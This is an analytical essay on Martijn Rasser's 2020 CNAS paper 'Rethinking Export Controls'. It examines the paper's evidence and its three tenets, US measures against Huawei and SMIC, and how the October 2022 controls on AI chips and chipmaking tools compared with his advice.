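# "Rethinking Export Controls": the 2020 CNAS Report and US Chip Controls on China

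## What was the report, and what prompted it?

*Rethinking Export Controls* is a short policy paper on US export controls, the legal rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a government licence to do so. The United States uses these rules to try to keep certain technology away from rivals, above all China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published the paper on 8 December 2020, in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term. Martijn Rasser, its sole author, thought the controls were becoming less effective and increasingly hurting the United States. He wanted the US government to work with allies, set a higher threshold for using controls, and tie them to a wider technology strategy.

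"Rethinking Export Controls" is short for a report, at some 3,000 words with 41 notes, and CNAS labelled it a commentary. It was one of several in a project on export controls that CNAS (2020) had announced on 9 June. At the launch, Ely Ratner, the think tank's executive vice president, said that Washington needed "a more strategic and systemic approach to this critical tool". CNAS takes no institutional positions, so this critique of the export control system is Rasser's own. He was a senior fellow in its technology and national security programme, and had earlier been a CIA intelligence officer and analyst, chief of staff at the investment research firm Muddy Waters Capital, and director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI startup. He thanks Elizabeth Rosenberg of CNAS for "substantive contributions" and Kevin Wolf for feedback. Wolf, by then a lawyer at Akin Gump, had run export administration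 at the Commerce Department as an assistant secretary.

### The legal tools

The controls apply to dual-use items, meaning products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Weapons and other military goods fall under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the dual-use controls. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For some applications, BIS announces a "presumption of denial" in advance, which means the exporter may still apply but should expect refusal.

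BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The act also required a search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that mattered to national security and were not on any existing list. In it, Congress favored multilateral controls, which several supplier countries agree on and apply together, as generally more effective in the long term than unilateral controls, which one country imposes alone (CNAS 2023). Rasser's first rule therefore matched Congress's stated view, and his complaint was about how controls were applied in practice.

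The Entity List made most of the news. On it, BIS names foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. BIS also applies end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item. It had long restricted certain sales to China for military purposes, and the law firm Dorsey (2021) notes that it expanded that rule in April 2020.

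Products made outside the United States can also need an American licence. Under the de minimis rule, they need one if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 percent. BIS can therefore block a $1,000 German instrument that contains $300 of controlled American parts, but not one that contains $200. The foreign direct product rule depends on whether the maker used US technology, software or equipment, regardless of the share of American content. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory with no American parts may therefore come under US control because its designers used American software or the factory uses American machines.

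The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 is the main forum for governments to coordinate export controls on dual-use items. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee whose members could send listed items to the Soviet Union only if all the others agreed. Wassenaar members have no such veto. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, described the arrangement as voluntary and aimed at no particular country in a speech to the CNAS project, *Export Controls and National Security Strategy in the 21st Century* (2020). He also pointed out that Russia has belonged from the beginning. This made Wassenaar poorly suited to a contest with China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, found in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) that allies often had no equivalent of the Entity List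 or the foreign direct product rule, so they could not simply copy American controls. Most could still restrict some advanced chips and chipmaking tools on their own authority, so willingness and enforcement are also a large part of the problem.

### Huawei, SMIC and the rest

BIS stretched these rules furthest for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. It put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) justifies the listing by citing a federal indictment on 13 counts, including supplying goods, technology and banking services to Iran in breach of US sanctions. From that day, anyone sending Huawei an item under BIS jurisdiction needed a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. A temporary general licence let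 some dealings continue while customers found other suppliers. BIS listed 46 more affiliates that August.

The listing did not stop Huawei from designing its own chips and having foreign factories make them with American software and machines. One possible response was to tighten the de minimis rule, but officials seemed to have shelved that idea after Trump tweeted that such measures would harm American industry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"*.

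BIS used the foreign direct product rule instead. Its new version, which took effect on 15 May 2020 and appeared in the Federal Register (2020) four days later, required a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs, if equipment essential to making them derived from specified American technology. Chips already in production had until 14 September to ship. The rule did not cover chips that other firms designed and sold off the shelf, so BIS widened it on 17 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the requirement to any foreign-made item derived from that American technology if it would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if a listed Huawei company took any part in the deal. BIS also ended the temporary licence, keeping only a narrow permission for security research on existing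 networks and equipment, and added 38 affiliates in 21 countries, which brought the total to 152. According to the Commerce Department (2020), foreign-made chips now faced the same restriction as comparable American ones. BIS used the foreign direct product rule again in October 2022, in its much broader chip controls on China.

In practice, BIS was less strict than its written rules. The law firm Hughes Hubbard observed at the end of 2020 that BIS had generally been approving sales to Huawei that did not support 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks.

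The Commerce Department reversed its position on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, within months. Earlier in 2020, it had told firms applying for "military end user" licences to sell to SMIC that they did not need them, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Then, in a letter dated 25 September, it told suppliers of certain equipment to apply for individual licences, citing an "unacceptable risk" of military use (The Japan Times, 2020). SMIC confirmed the restrictions on 4 October, and its Hong Kong shares fell more than 5 percent the next day, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Confirms U.S. Export Curbs* (2020).

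The US added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, ten days after Rasser's paper came out, so he cannot have been criticising that decision. The listing was also narrower than the measure against Huawei. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS presumed denial only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing) and judged everything else case by case. A Commerce official told reporters that SMIC did not yet have the technology for that level and "would need a U.S. tool" to get there. He called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily (2020). Officials were relying on the kind of chokepoint Rasser had just urged them to look for, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that a buyer cannot easily replace.

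A Dutch company, ASML, controlled the tightest chokepoint in chipmaking. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government had let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse in 2019 and had not renewed it. Rasser does not discuss the episode, which is odd because it would have been one of the best examples for his argument about allies.

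On 6 January 2020 the administration also announced a licence requirement for exports of AI software used with satellite imagery. Bown (2020), an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, noted that an American company had never before needed a special licence to sell such software abroad. The measure was small compared with the Huawei rules, but it showed that the US government was willing to require export licences for AI.

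### The argument in August 2020

On 13 August, four days before the second Huawei rule, CNAS published the first essays of its series under the title *Export Controls Are a Defining Instrument of U.S. National Security*. Most of the contributors were lawyers or former officials, and most distrusted controls that the United States imposed alone.

Wolf gave the most exact test. He argued that a unilateral control works if the item confers a military or intelligence advantage that is inherent or not widely available. Otherwise, the control gives companies elsewhere a reason to develop and make the same item, so the country of concern can still get it and industry in the country that imposed the control suffers. His firm, Akin Gump, summarised this argument in *Center for a New American Security Publishes Kevin Wolf Article* (2020). People in the field call such replacement sales by foreign competitors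 backfilling. Wolf's answer to the objection that agreement among allies takes years was to put more resources into the process, or to settle for a smaller group of the countries that make the item, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Experts Argue for More Effective, Multilateral US Export Controls* (2020).

In *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute argued that a firm facing stricter rules than its foreign rivals will either move production to a looser jurisdiction or stay, comply, and lose the sales that pay for its research. He pointed to commercial satellites, where the American share of the market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005 under tighter controls than other countries had. The example is a good one, but the figures begin three years before the 1998 ITAR rules for satellites, and they cannot by themselves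 show how much of the fall the controls caused.

Amanda DeBusk, a partner at the law firm Dechert, was fairly content with the traditional aim of keeping military adversaries several years behind, which she said "has served us well". In *As Warfighting Becomes High-Tech, Export Controls are the Front Line* (2020), she wrote that technology eventually leaks out, but that controls do the most good where the United States has a lead no other country can match. William Reinsch, a former Commerce undersecretary for export administration, had less confidence in delay. In *Trade Controls Are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020), he wrote that the policy had "run out of gas" because it had depended on adversaries who could not develop their own alternatives, and China could. He still thought it would be worth making China take ten years instead of five to acquire a technology, at ten times the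 planned cost, if the United States used the time to advance faster.

The harder disagreement was over what the controls were for. In *Export Controls Are Bigger and Broader. But Are We Safer?* (2020), Peter Harrell, a former State Department official, asked whether they should serve only national security and foreign policy or should also preserve American economic preeminence. He thought controls were likely to be effective only once policymakers had a clear answer. Chorzempa answered that other countries would join in against a well-defined security threat but were unlikely to help hold back China's technological development in general. Peter Lichtenbaum, a partner at Covington & Burling, reached much the same view in *On Export Controls, the United States Must Focus on Effectiveness* (2020).

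But in his own August essay, Rasser argued that the best technology controls directly target indigenization, a country's effort to make at home what it now imports. He kept that position in December while also demanding cooperation with allies. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if Chorzempa and Lichtenbaum were right, fewer allies would support controls with broader aims. Ashley Feng, a former CNAS researcher, warned that more American controls would only lead China to strengthen its self-sufficiency.

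Ford presented the administration's case to the project on 19 August, two days after BIS widened the Huawei rule. He began by describing China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which technology, talent and resources are meant to flow freely between civilian and military industry. If China works this way, a sale to a civilian company may strengthen the army, and a licensing system that sorts buyers into civilian and military ones will miss it. Ford said this was why the April 2020 rule covered commercial companies whose functions support military uses. China still depended on foreign technology in some critical areas, which he saw as a chance to make its military progress slower than America's. He thought this would require every country outside China that had the technology to take part, and he spoke of building "coalitions of caution". He also reported that 14 government "sprint groups"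 were studying possible new controls under the 2018 act, in fields including artificial intelligence.

Ford and his hosts largely agreed about allies, and the CNAS paper accepts his point about military-civil fusion. They disagreed about how well the administration was doing. Ford called its approach strategic and systematic, while Rasser would later call it "haphazard and blunt". Ford's evidence for success was thin. He took China's vehement complaints as a sign that the controls were starting to have an effect, but Beijing had reason to complain whether or not they were. He had also said at the start that he would leave trade and economic policy aside, so he did not discuss the costs to American companies, which were the basis of Rasser's case that December.

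## What does the report argue, and how strong is its evidence?

Rasser argues that export controls were working less well and costing American firms more because foreign buyers had more ways around them. In the mid-20th century, the United States led the world in most technologies, and a buyer refused by Washington often had no other supplier. By 2020, the buyer could often find another supplier, copy the product or steal the design.

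### The three trends

Rasser's main evidence for lost dominance is the US share of world spending on research and development (R&D), which fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2018. The figures come from *Global Research and Development Expenditures* (2020), a fact sheet by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The share fell because R&D spending grew faster abroad. American R&D still grew fivefold after inflation between 1960 and 2016, according to the Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2018). The American share was also unusually high in 1960, when much of the developed world was still recovering from the Second World War. Rasser expected the share to keep shrinking, but a 2021 update of *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo 2021) put it at 30 percent for 2019, which suggests that it had levelled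 off.

The same data support working with allies, though Rasser does not use them that way. In 2016 the United States accounted for 28.4 percent of world R&D and China for 25.1 percent. Adding Japan, Germany, South Korea, France, Britain, Taiwan and Italy brings the American side's share to nearly 59 percent.

In the CNAS paper, Rasser writes that defence R&D is "on the same track", with the United States at 36 percent of global spending in 1960 and 3.7 percent in 2016. The 3.7 percent appears to be US defence R&D as a share of all the world's R&D, civilian and military, which is how the Congressional Research Service defines it, and not as a share of the world's defence R&D. In 2016 the United States accounted for 28 percent of world R&D, the federal government funded 24 percent of that, and 54 percent of the federal money went to defence. Multiplied together, these shares give about 3.6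 percent. Among governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China or Russia, the US share of defence R&D was 87.8 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Other OECD Countries’ Government Expenditures on Defense R&D*.

The figure still supports Rasser's argument when read correctly. Businesses funded 33 percent of American R&D in 1960 and 70 percent in 2018. They develop technology for customers worldwide, and a government has less control over where that technology ends up than when the military was paying for it.

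Know-how has spread too. Rasser's example is the iPod, which Apple designed in California. Toshiba built the hard drive in China and the Philippines, and Taiwanese firms assembled the device in China. Chip production is even more complicated. South Korea had two-thirds of the market for memory chips, Europe almost half of the market for discrete semiconductors (single components such as transistors), and Asia 80 percent of contract chipmaking, assembly and testing. But a handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled nearly two-thirds of the market for chipmaking tools. Chip production had spread much further than production of the tools it depended on, which matters a good deal for where controls can work, though Rasser does not draw that conclusion.

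The remaining trend Rasser identifies is that countries get round controls, legally and illegally. China's military aircraft industry used joint production, reverse engineering and theft to acquire controlled technology, including avionics, fire-control radar and composite materials. Rasser writes that Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had earlier set out to absorb foreign technology, spread it through their economies and build on it. China has relied particularly on industrial espionage, cyber theft, academic exchanges and the mining of openly available data.

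### The six consequences

Rasser argues that these trends are aggravating six side effects of export controls: American firms lose sales, foreign firms redesign their products to avoid American parts, competitors fill the gap, joint research with allies suffers, China works harder to develop its own technology, and companies cannot plan.

His evidence of lost sales comes mainly from satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under ITAR, the export rules for weapons, and he reports that the American share of the world market fell from about 75 percent before the change to less than half by 2012. His source is *Written Testimony for Patricia A. Cooper* (2012). Cooper was president of the Satellite Industry Association and was asking Congress to loosen the rules. Even so, she admitted that the direct impact was "difficult to quantify".

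Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, offers other explanations for the fall: the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, when the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and European and Chinese space programmes that would have grown anyway. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so some of the high American sales of 1996 to 1998 came from orders placed under an earlier period of ITAR control. The hardest fact for Rasser to explain is that the American share reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules still applied.

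US satellite makers probably did lose some sales because of export controls. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US export rules after 1999 and ordered from European and Israeli firms instead. In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Such cases are better evidence than market share, which also changes with the business cycle.

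Rasser also cites a government survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), in which 35 percent of nearly 1,000 respondents reported losing sales because of export controls between 2009 and 2012. These respondents were the 995 organisations, out of 3,780 surveyed, that had used the export control system. Those reporting losses estimated them by choosing from ranges, which added up to between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years. About two-thirds put their losses below $2 million. The firms had an interest in looser rules and could not always know why a customer had gone elsewhere. But the percentage leaves out firms that no longer exported space products at all because of the rules, so the survey could overstate or understate the losses. Hoffner reports that an earlier estimate, $2.35 billion for 2003 to 2006, equalled about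 1 percent of the American space industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales.

Foreign firms can also avoid American controls by changing their products. Rasser discusses the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product needs a US licence for sale to a restricted buyer if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Suppose a foreign firm makes a $1,000 instrument that contains $260 of these parts, or 26 percent. If the firm adds $50 of foreign labour or materials, the American share drops to 24.8 percent and the firm no longer needs a licence, even though the instrument still contains every American part. The firm could also replace $10 of American parts with equally good foreign ones at the same price, which would add no cost but take business from an American supplier. Rasser names no firm that has inflated its foreign costs to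 avoid the rule.

The foreign direct product rule closes this loophole because it applies whatever the share of American content. A factory that uses the specified American machines cannot exempt its chips by raising their price. It would have to replace the machines, which is far harder. Rasser describes the reaction to this rule but never mentions the rule itself, although BIS had already used it against Huawei. Huawei was planning a chip plant without American technology, and ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told investors in October 2020 that the company was looking at non-American alternatives for some measuring tools. This does not show that ASML would switch, and Rasser concedes that removing American technology from chipmaking can be very difficult.

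Rasser's evidence for backfilling comes mainly from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a study by Congress's audit agency of chipmaking tools sold to China. American officials had tried to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art, but by 2002 it was less than one generation behind. He blames this largely on European and Japanese firms, which kept selling China more advanced tools. But GAO found that American firms were selling such tools too, with their government's permission. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, the US government reviewed licence applications for nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking tools and materials for China, and denied only 0.4 percent of the tools by value. The policy might have failed even if allies had refused to sell, because the United States was barely applying it.

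The same study contains clearer cases of backfilling. In 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey firm, sell a machine for making compound semiconductors to a research institute in Hebei, and the institute bought a similar one from Aixtron in Germany. In 2001 a California firm, ETEC, lost an order from SMIC to the Swedish firm Micronic while it waited for a licence. The Commerce Department later let SMIC buy a more advanced ETEC machine. GAO could verify only these two of the six lost sales that American companies had reported, and it found that licence denials had not had a major economic impact on the industry.

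Rasser's other example of backfilling is the "ITAR-free" satellite, which European firms sold as containing no parts under American arms controls. He writes, again relying on Cooper's 2012 testimony, that these satellites often sell for more than American ones. Their main manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the whole line by 2013, according to Hoffner. The State Department had also discovered that the company's best-selling model contained American parts that had needed licences all along.

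Rasser's most serious example of export controls hampering joint research is the F-35 fighter. Britain was America's main partner in the programme, but ITAR made it hard to transfer technical data, and the two governments argued over access to the plane's software source code. British officials seriously considered pulling out in 2005 before the governments reached an agreement. The controls have also caused trouble for universities, which may need permission to show a foreign scholar a laboratory or present unpublished work at a conference. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that 28 percent of universities using the export control system had changed their R&D spending because of it, compared with 9 percent of commercial organisations.

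The F-35, satellite and university examples all concern ITAR, which is a problem for a paper that mostly proposes changes to dual-use controls. ITAR was much stricter. As Cooper explained, it had no de minimis rule, so a single American component brought an entire foreign satellite under US control. Foreign manufacturers therefore had a stronger reason to avoid American parts than they would under the dual-use rules.

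Rasser's evidence on indigenization is more recent and concerns China directly. Chinese chipmakers were stepping up efforts to use domestic or other non-American equipment, and Chinese leaders cited the measures against Huawei as the reason to press harder for self-sufficiency. But GAO had already reported in 2002 that China aimed to make its own semiconductors and planned as many as 20 new factories, so controls may have added urgency and money to the plan but did not create it. Rasser admits that China had made limited progress on chips and jet engines after decades of trying. He worries that the effort would still produce more engineers, more research and more theft, and make China a stronger competitor in the long run.

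Finally, Rasser says that vague rules keep companies from planning. The memory-chip maker Micron complained in 2019 that its long-term sales were suffering while it waited for decisions on licences for China. Several American competitors had concluded that the same controls did not apply to their products and kept selling. This is a good example because it involves dual-use controls and a recent measure, but it mainly supports clearer rules and faster decisions, which the government could provide without reducing the number of controls.

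The cases mostly concern finished goods or satellites that a buyer could get elsewhere, and they offer much less evidence about chokepoints. Even the 2002 study of chipmaking tools describes a market in which European and Japanese firms were free to sell, so it cannot show what would happen if every important supplier refused. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, describes similar self-inflicted damage in machine tools and encryption software, but he makes an exception for chipmaking tools. Rasser's evidence is good support for avoiding controls that competitors can easily undercut, but weak support for his further claim that controls can work well at a chokepoint.

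### The three tenets

The CNAS paper turns the argument into three tenets for future policy:

1. "Work with allies." In most cases the United States should design and uphold controls together with other leading technological democracies, because it rarely has enough power to succeed alone.
2. "Raise the threshold." Controls should undermine a rival's indigenization and should not be a tactic for winning concessions. The government needs to know where the chokepoints are, and should use controls only "if no viable alternative technology acquisition pathways exist".
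3. "Reframe the goal." Controls should be part of national strategies for technology and economic statecraft, and should protect selected American advantages. The United States should invest in the next generation of technology at the same time.

The advice about allies has the best support. The United States refused the Emcore sale, but China still got the technology because Germany allowed its sale. But Rasser overstates how well the existing forum for cooperation works. He writes that controls on dual-use goods still work reasonably well when countries apply them together, "such as through the Wassenaar Arrangement". The GAO study he cites elsewhere found that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking tools, because the United States was the only member that considered these purchases a concern.

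Rasser warns that controls speed up indigenization, yet says they are most effective when they target it, advice that CNAS (2021) repeated in January. These claims can both be true, because a ban makes a country more determined to build a technology but may also take away the means to do so. The ban mostly adds determination if the country can still buy what it needs elsewhere, but when every supplier refuses, determination and money may achieve little for years. His position therefore depends on finding real chokepoints and judging how long they will last. He offers no way to estimate that, and he gives no historical example of a control that held back indigenization.

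Rasser has a similar difficulty with end-use controls. He says it is hard to stop particular organisations from getting technology, or to prevent particular uses of it, because so many suppliers have it and most of it has several uses. Yet he wants to keep end-use controls against human rights violations as an "important exception". He argues that such controls are feasible when the relevant countries design them together. That would help with backfilling, but someone still has to check what the buyer does with the product. GAO found that American officials in China had made no such checks on chipmaking tools in five years, and that the Chinese government decided when they could make checks. A better defence might be that a government can refuse to supply tools of repression, even if the buyer will get them elsewhere, because it does not want its own companies to take part. Rasser does not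 make this argument, and it would require a different test of success from the one he applies to other controls.

The paper ends with six questions for officials to work through with others in a formal process. Some are about how to coordinate investment and technology transfers with like-minded countries, where the United States should invest, and what new legal arrangements cooperation would need. The most important is how much economic harm to American firms is tolerable for the sake of national security, along with the related question of when that harm would itself weaken security. Without an answer, officials who followed the advice to "raise the threshold" would not know how far to raise it. The space firms, for example, estimated their lost sales at up to $2 billion over four years. Even officials who accepted that figure could not tell from Rasser's paper whether keeping satellite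 technology from China was worth the loss.

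## What did its author advise on chips and AI, and how did the 2022 controls compare?

"Rethinking Export Controls," published in December 2020, does not specify which technologies the United States should control. Rasser had discussed chips on 22 July that year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee about economic competition with China. China wanted its own advanced chip factories but depended on foreign machines to equip them. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the market for those machines. "This is huge leverage," Rasser said, according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *U.S.-China* (2021). He wanted the three countries to jointly restrict sales of the machines to China. He also proposed that a group of democracies build new chip factories outside China, which would give the toolmakers other customers. His opening statement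 did not call for controls on chips themselves.

### Control the tools, sell the chips

Rasser made the distinction explicit in CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), which he wrote with Megan Lamberth and published on 13 January, five weeks after the paper. They wanted allied controls to focus on the tools and know-how for making chips rather than on the chips themselves, most of which they described as commodity items. They thought it was not in the allies' interest for China to learn to design and make the most advanced chips, but that American firms could sell it chips without harming US security. The sales earned American companies money and gave China less reason to make its own chips. At an event early in 2021, Rasser argued that restricting chip sales was speeding up China's efforts to make its own, according to 3D InCites' *Revamping U.S. Export Controls to Benefit the Global Semiconductor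 Supply Chain* (2021).

Rasser and Lamberth listed AI among the "keystone" technologies in which the United States had to lead. They advised investment and proposed no export controls on AI. They recommended that the government give researchers shared computing power and data through a National Research Cloud, and agree with like-minded countries on norms for using AI. Restricting the chips that AI runs on, an obvious way to slow Chinese developers, would have conflicted with their advice to keep selling chips.

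Others had already made the case for controlling tools. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a more detailed version, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They explained that tools account for as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a chip factory, and that China made only about 2 percent of the world's supply. The allies already required licences for lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nanometres and below, but they usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to stop granting these licences. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would then fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent as its existing machines gradually wore out.

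Khan and Flynn also wanted to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial purposes, so that Chinese factories would not win that business. Once China depended on imported chips, the democracies could deny them to its military and surveillance agencies. This is a better reason to sell chips than Rasser's, because the sales create leverage. But it relies on controlling who uses each chip, which Rasser considered difficult. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that Khan and Flynn presented the plan to a Commerce Department advisory committee on 29 July 2020, a week after Rasser's testimony, and said the United States should pursue only multilateral controls.

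Rasser's figures for the toolmakers' market share differ. In the December paper he gives the three countries "nearly two-thirds", citing a 2019 working paper from the US International Trade Commission. He had earlier testified that it was 90 percent, and Khan and Flynn had said over 90 percent. The figures may measure different things, since the paper refers to "a handful of firms" in those countries and the testimony to the countries' companies as a whole. The gap matters less than it seems, because an advanced factory needs dozens of kinds of tool and cannot run if even one essential kind is missing. China could find suppliers for a third of the market and still be unable to replace ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

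### The rule of 7 October 2022

Under Joe Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools at the same time, along with services by Americans, parts for Chinese toolmakers, and supercomputers.

An AI chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of two thresholds. The first was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second meets the second threshold, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. BIS included the data threshold because developers train large AI models on many chips working together. Computers containing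 such chips also needed a licence, and BIS would deny these licences by default.

Factories outside the United States made these chips, so BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule to cover them, as it had for Huawei. According to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), all chip factories used at least some American equipment, so the rule covered every such chip in the world. Under the rule, a Chinese company that had used certain American software to design such a chip also needed a licence to send the design to a factory abroad.

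For tools, BIS first listed specific machines for making advanced logic chips, the processors that do a computer's calculations. This mainly affected two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and covered only machines that had no foreign alternative at the time. BIS then went further and required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would go to a Chinese plant making chips beyond certain limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the limits as follows:

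| Type of chip | A plant in China was covered if it made |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| DRAM (working memory) | chips at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND (storage memory) | chips with 128 layers or more |

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned plants and judged licences for plants owned by multinationals case by case. Rasser and Wolf write that the administration did not restrict equipment specific to advanced memory chips. That is true of the list of restricted machines, but the rule on plants also covered memory factories.

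US citizens, permanent residents and companies now also needed a licence to support these plants, even just to service a foreign machine outside US jurisdiction. Earlier controls of this kind generally applied only when the American knew the work contributed to a prohibited use, such as nuclear weapons or missiles. BIS said China's military-civil fusion policy had made this harder to tell, the same argument Ford had made in 2020. ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura took their American staff off such work shortly after the announcement.

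BIS also tried to stop China from building its own chipmaking tools by requiring licences for items that would be used to develop or produce them there, whether or not the tools were advanced. The supercomputer rule covered machines in China with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion high-precision calculations a second) in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

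### Where the rule followed the advice, and where it did not

The rule was closest to Rasser's thinking in trying to stop indigenization. BIS wrote that China's ability to make these chips at home would be "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The rule restricted China's access to the machines, the people who kept them running, and the parts Chinese firms would need to build replacements, without seeking a concession from Beijing in return. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a few generations behind, but Rasser and Wolf describe the new aim as freezing its capabilities where they were.

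The administration also connected the rule to a wider strategy, as Rasser's third tenet required. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), BIS officials linked the rule to a September speech in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Congress had passed subsidies for American chip factories and research that summer, so the government was combining controls with investment.

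Rasser had advised acting with allies, but the administration imposed the controls alone. BIS called the new chip control "unilateral" and said it would adopt multilateral controls instead if one of the international regimes agreed on them. It said in its press release that it had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but none had agreed to match the controls. BIS had recently implemented multilateral controls on some other advanced semiconductor technology, so that route was still available, though slower. Rasser had also wanted officials to work through the costs with industry and others in a formal process. BIS instead cited an "urgent need", put the tool controls into force the day it announced them, and took comments until December.

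The ban on AI chips was the other clear departure from the report's advice. Rasser and Lamberth had said that chip sales to China were safe, and they made no exception for advanced AI chips. The rule did not, however, cover most chips, including the commodity products that made up most of the trade. BIS expected the controls on AI chips and the computers containing them to produce 1,600 of about 1,700 extra licence applications a year.

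### Rasser's defence of the rule

Rasser, who by then directed CNAS's technology programme, defended the rule in an article with Kevin Wolf on 13 December 2022. They thought that it had flaws but that the administration "got the scope, scale, and, critically, the timing right".

Rasser and Wolf argued for acting before the allies agreed, partly because waiting had not worked. American officials had been discussing tools with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office. The Dutch were willing to block extreme ultraviolet machines and sales for military use, but did not accept that tools for 16- and 14-nanometre chips, which mostly end up in commercial products, were a comparable threat. They also had money at stake, since China provided nearly 15 percent of ASML's revenue. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to move without the Dutch. By restricting its own companies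 first, Washington showed that it had "skin in the game". Rasser and Wolf also thought the arrival of much better AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, made delay more dangerous.

Rasser and Wolf then took up the objection that the United States was wasting its future leverage over Chinese AI. The computing power needed for the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months, or growing more than fivefold in two years. If this continued, Chinese developers would need American chips more each year, and a later ban would hurt them more. Rasser and Wolf doubted that anyone could count on the trend. China was hiding its progress, which made forecasting hard, and the cost of training gave researchers a strong incentive to find methods that needed less computing. Developers could also rent computing power outside China. Neither the American rule nor any allied one prohibited this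 unless the provider knew that the service was for weapons of mass destruction.

These are good reasons to doubt that the leverage would grow, but they also make the ban look weaker. If Chinese developers can train models on fewer chips, or use chips in another country, a ban will hurt them less whenever it starts. The argument supports using an advantage before it fades, but gives little reason to think the advantage was large.

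Rasser had changed his position on chips. In January 2021 he thought that selling them to China was safe and reduced its motive to make its own, but in December 2022 he defended a ban on the most advanced ones. He and Wolf answer the objection that such a ban would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, but they do not mention that Rasser used to make that objection himself. They accept that Beijing would now want self-sufficiency more, but argue that "China cannot will its way to autarky" because it had missed its 2015 targets, corruption was holding the industry back, and it lacked skills and components that money alone could not supply.

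Rasser does not explain why he changed his mind. The new chips and China's military programmes may have persuaded him that AI chips were a special case. He could also have argued that controls on tools made a chip ban less risky. He and Wolf nearly make this argument when they say the new controls would worsen China's shortages. It would reasonably reconcile the two positions, but only if China cannot get the tools from someone else.

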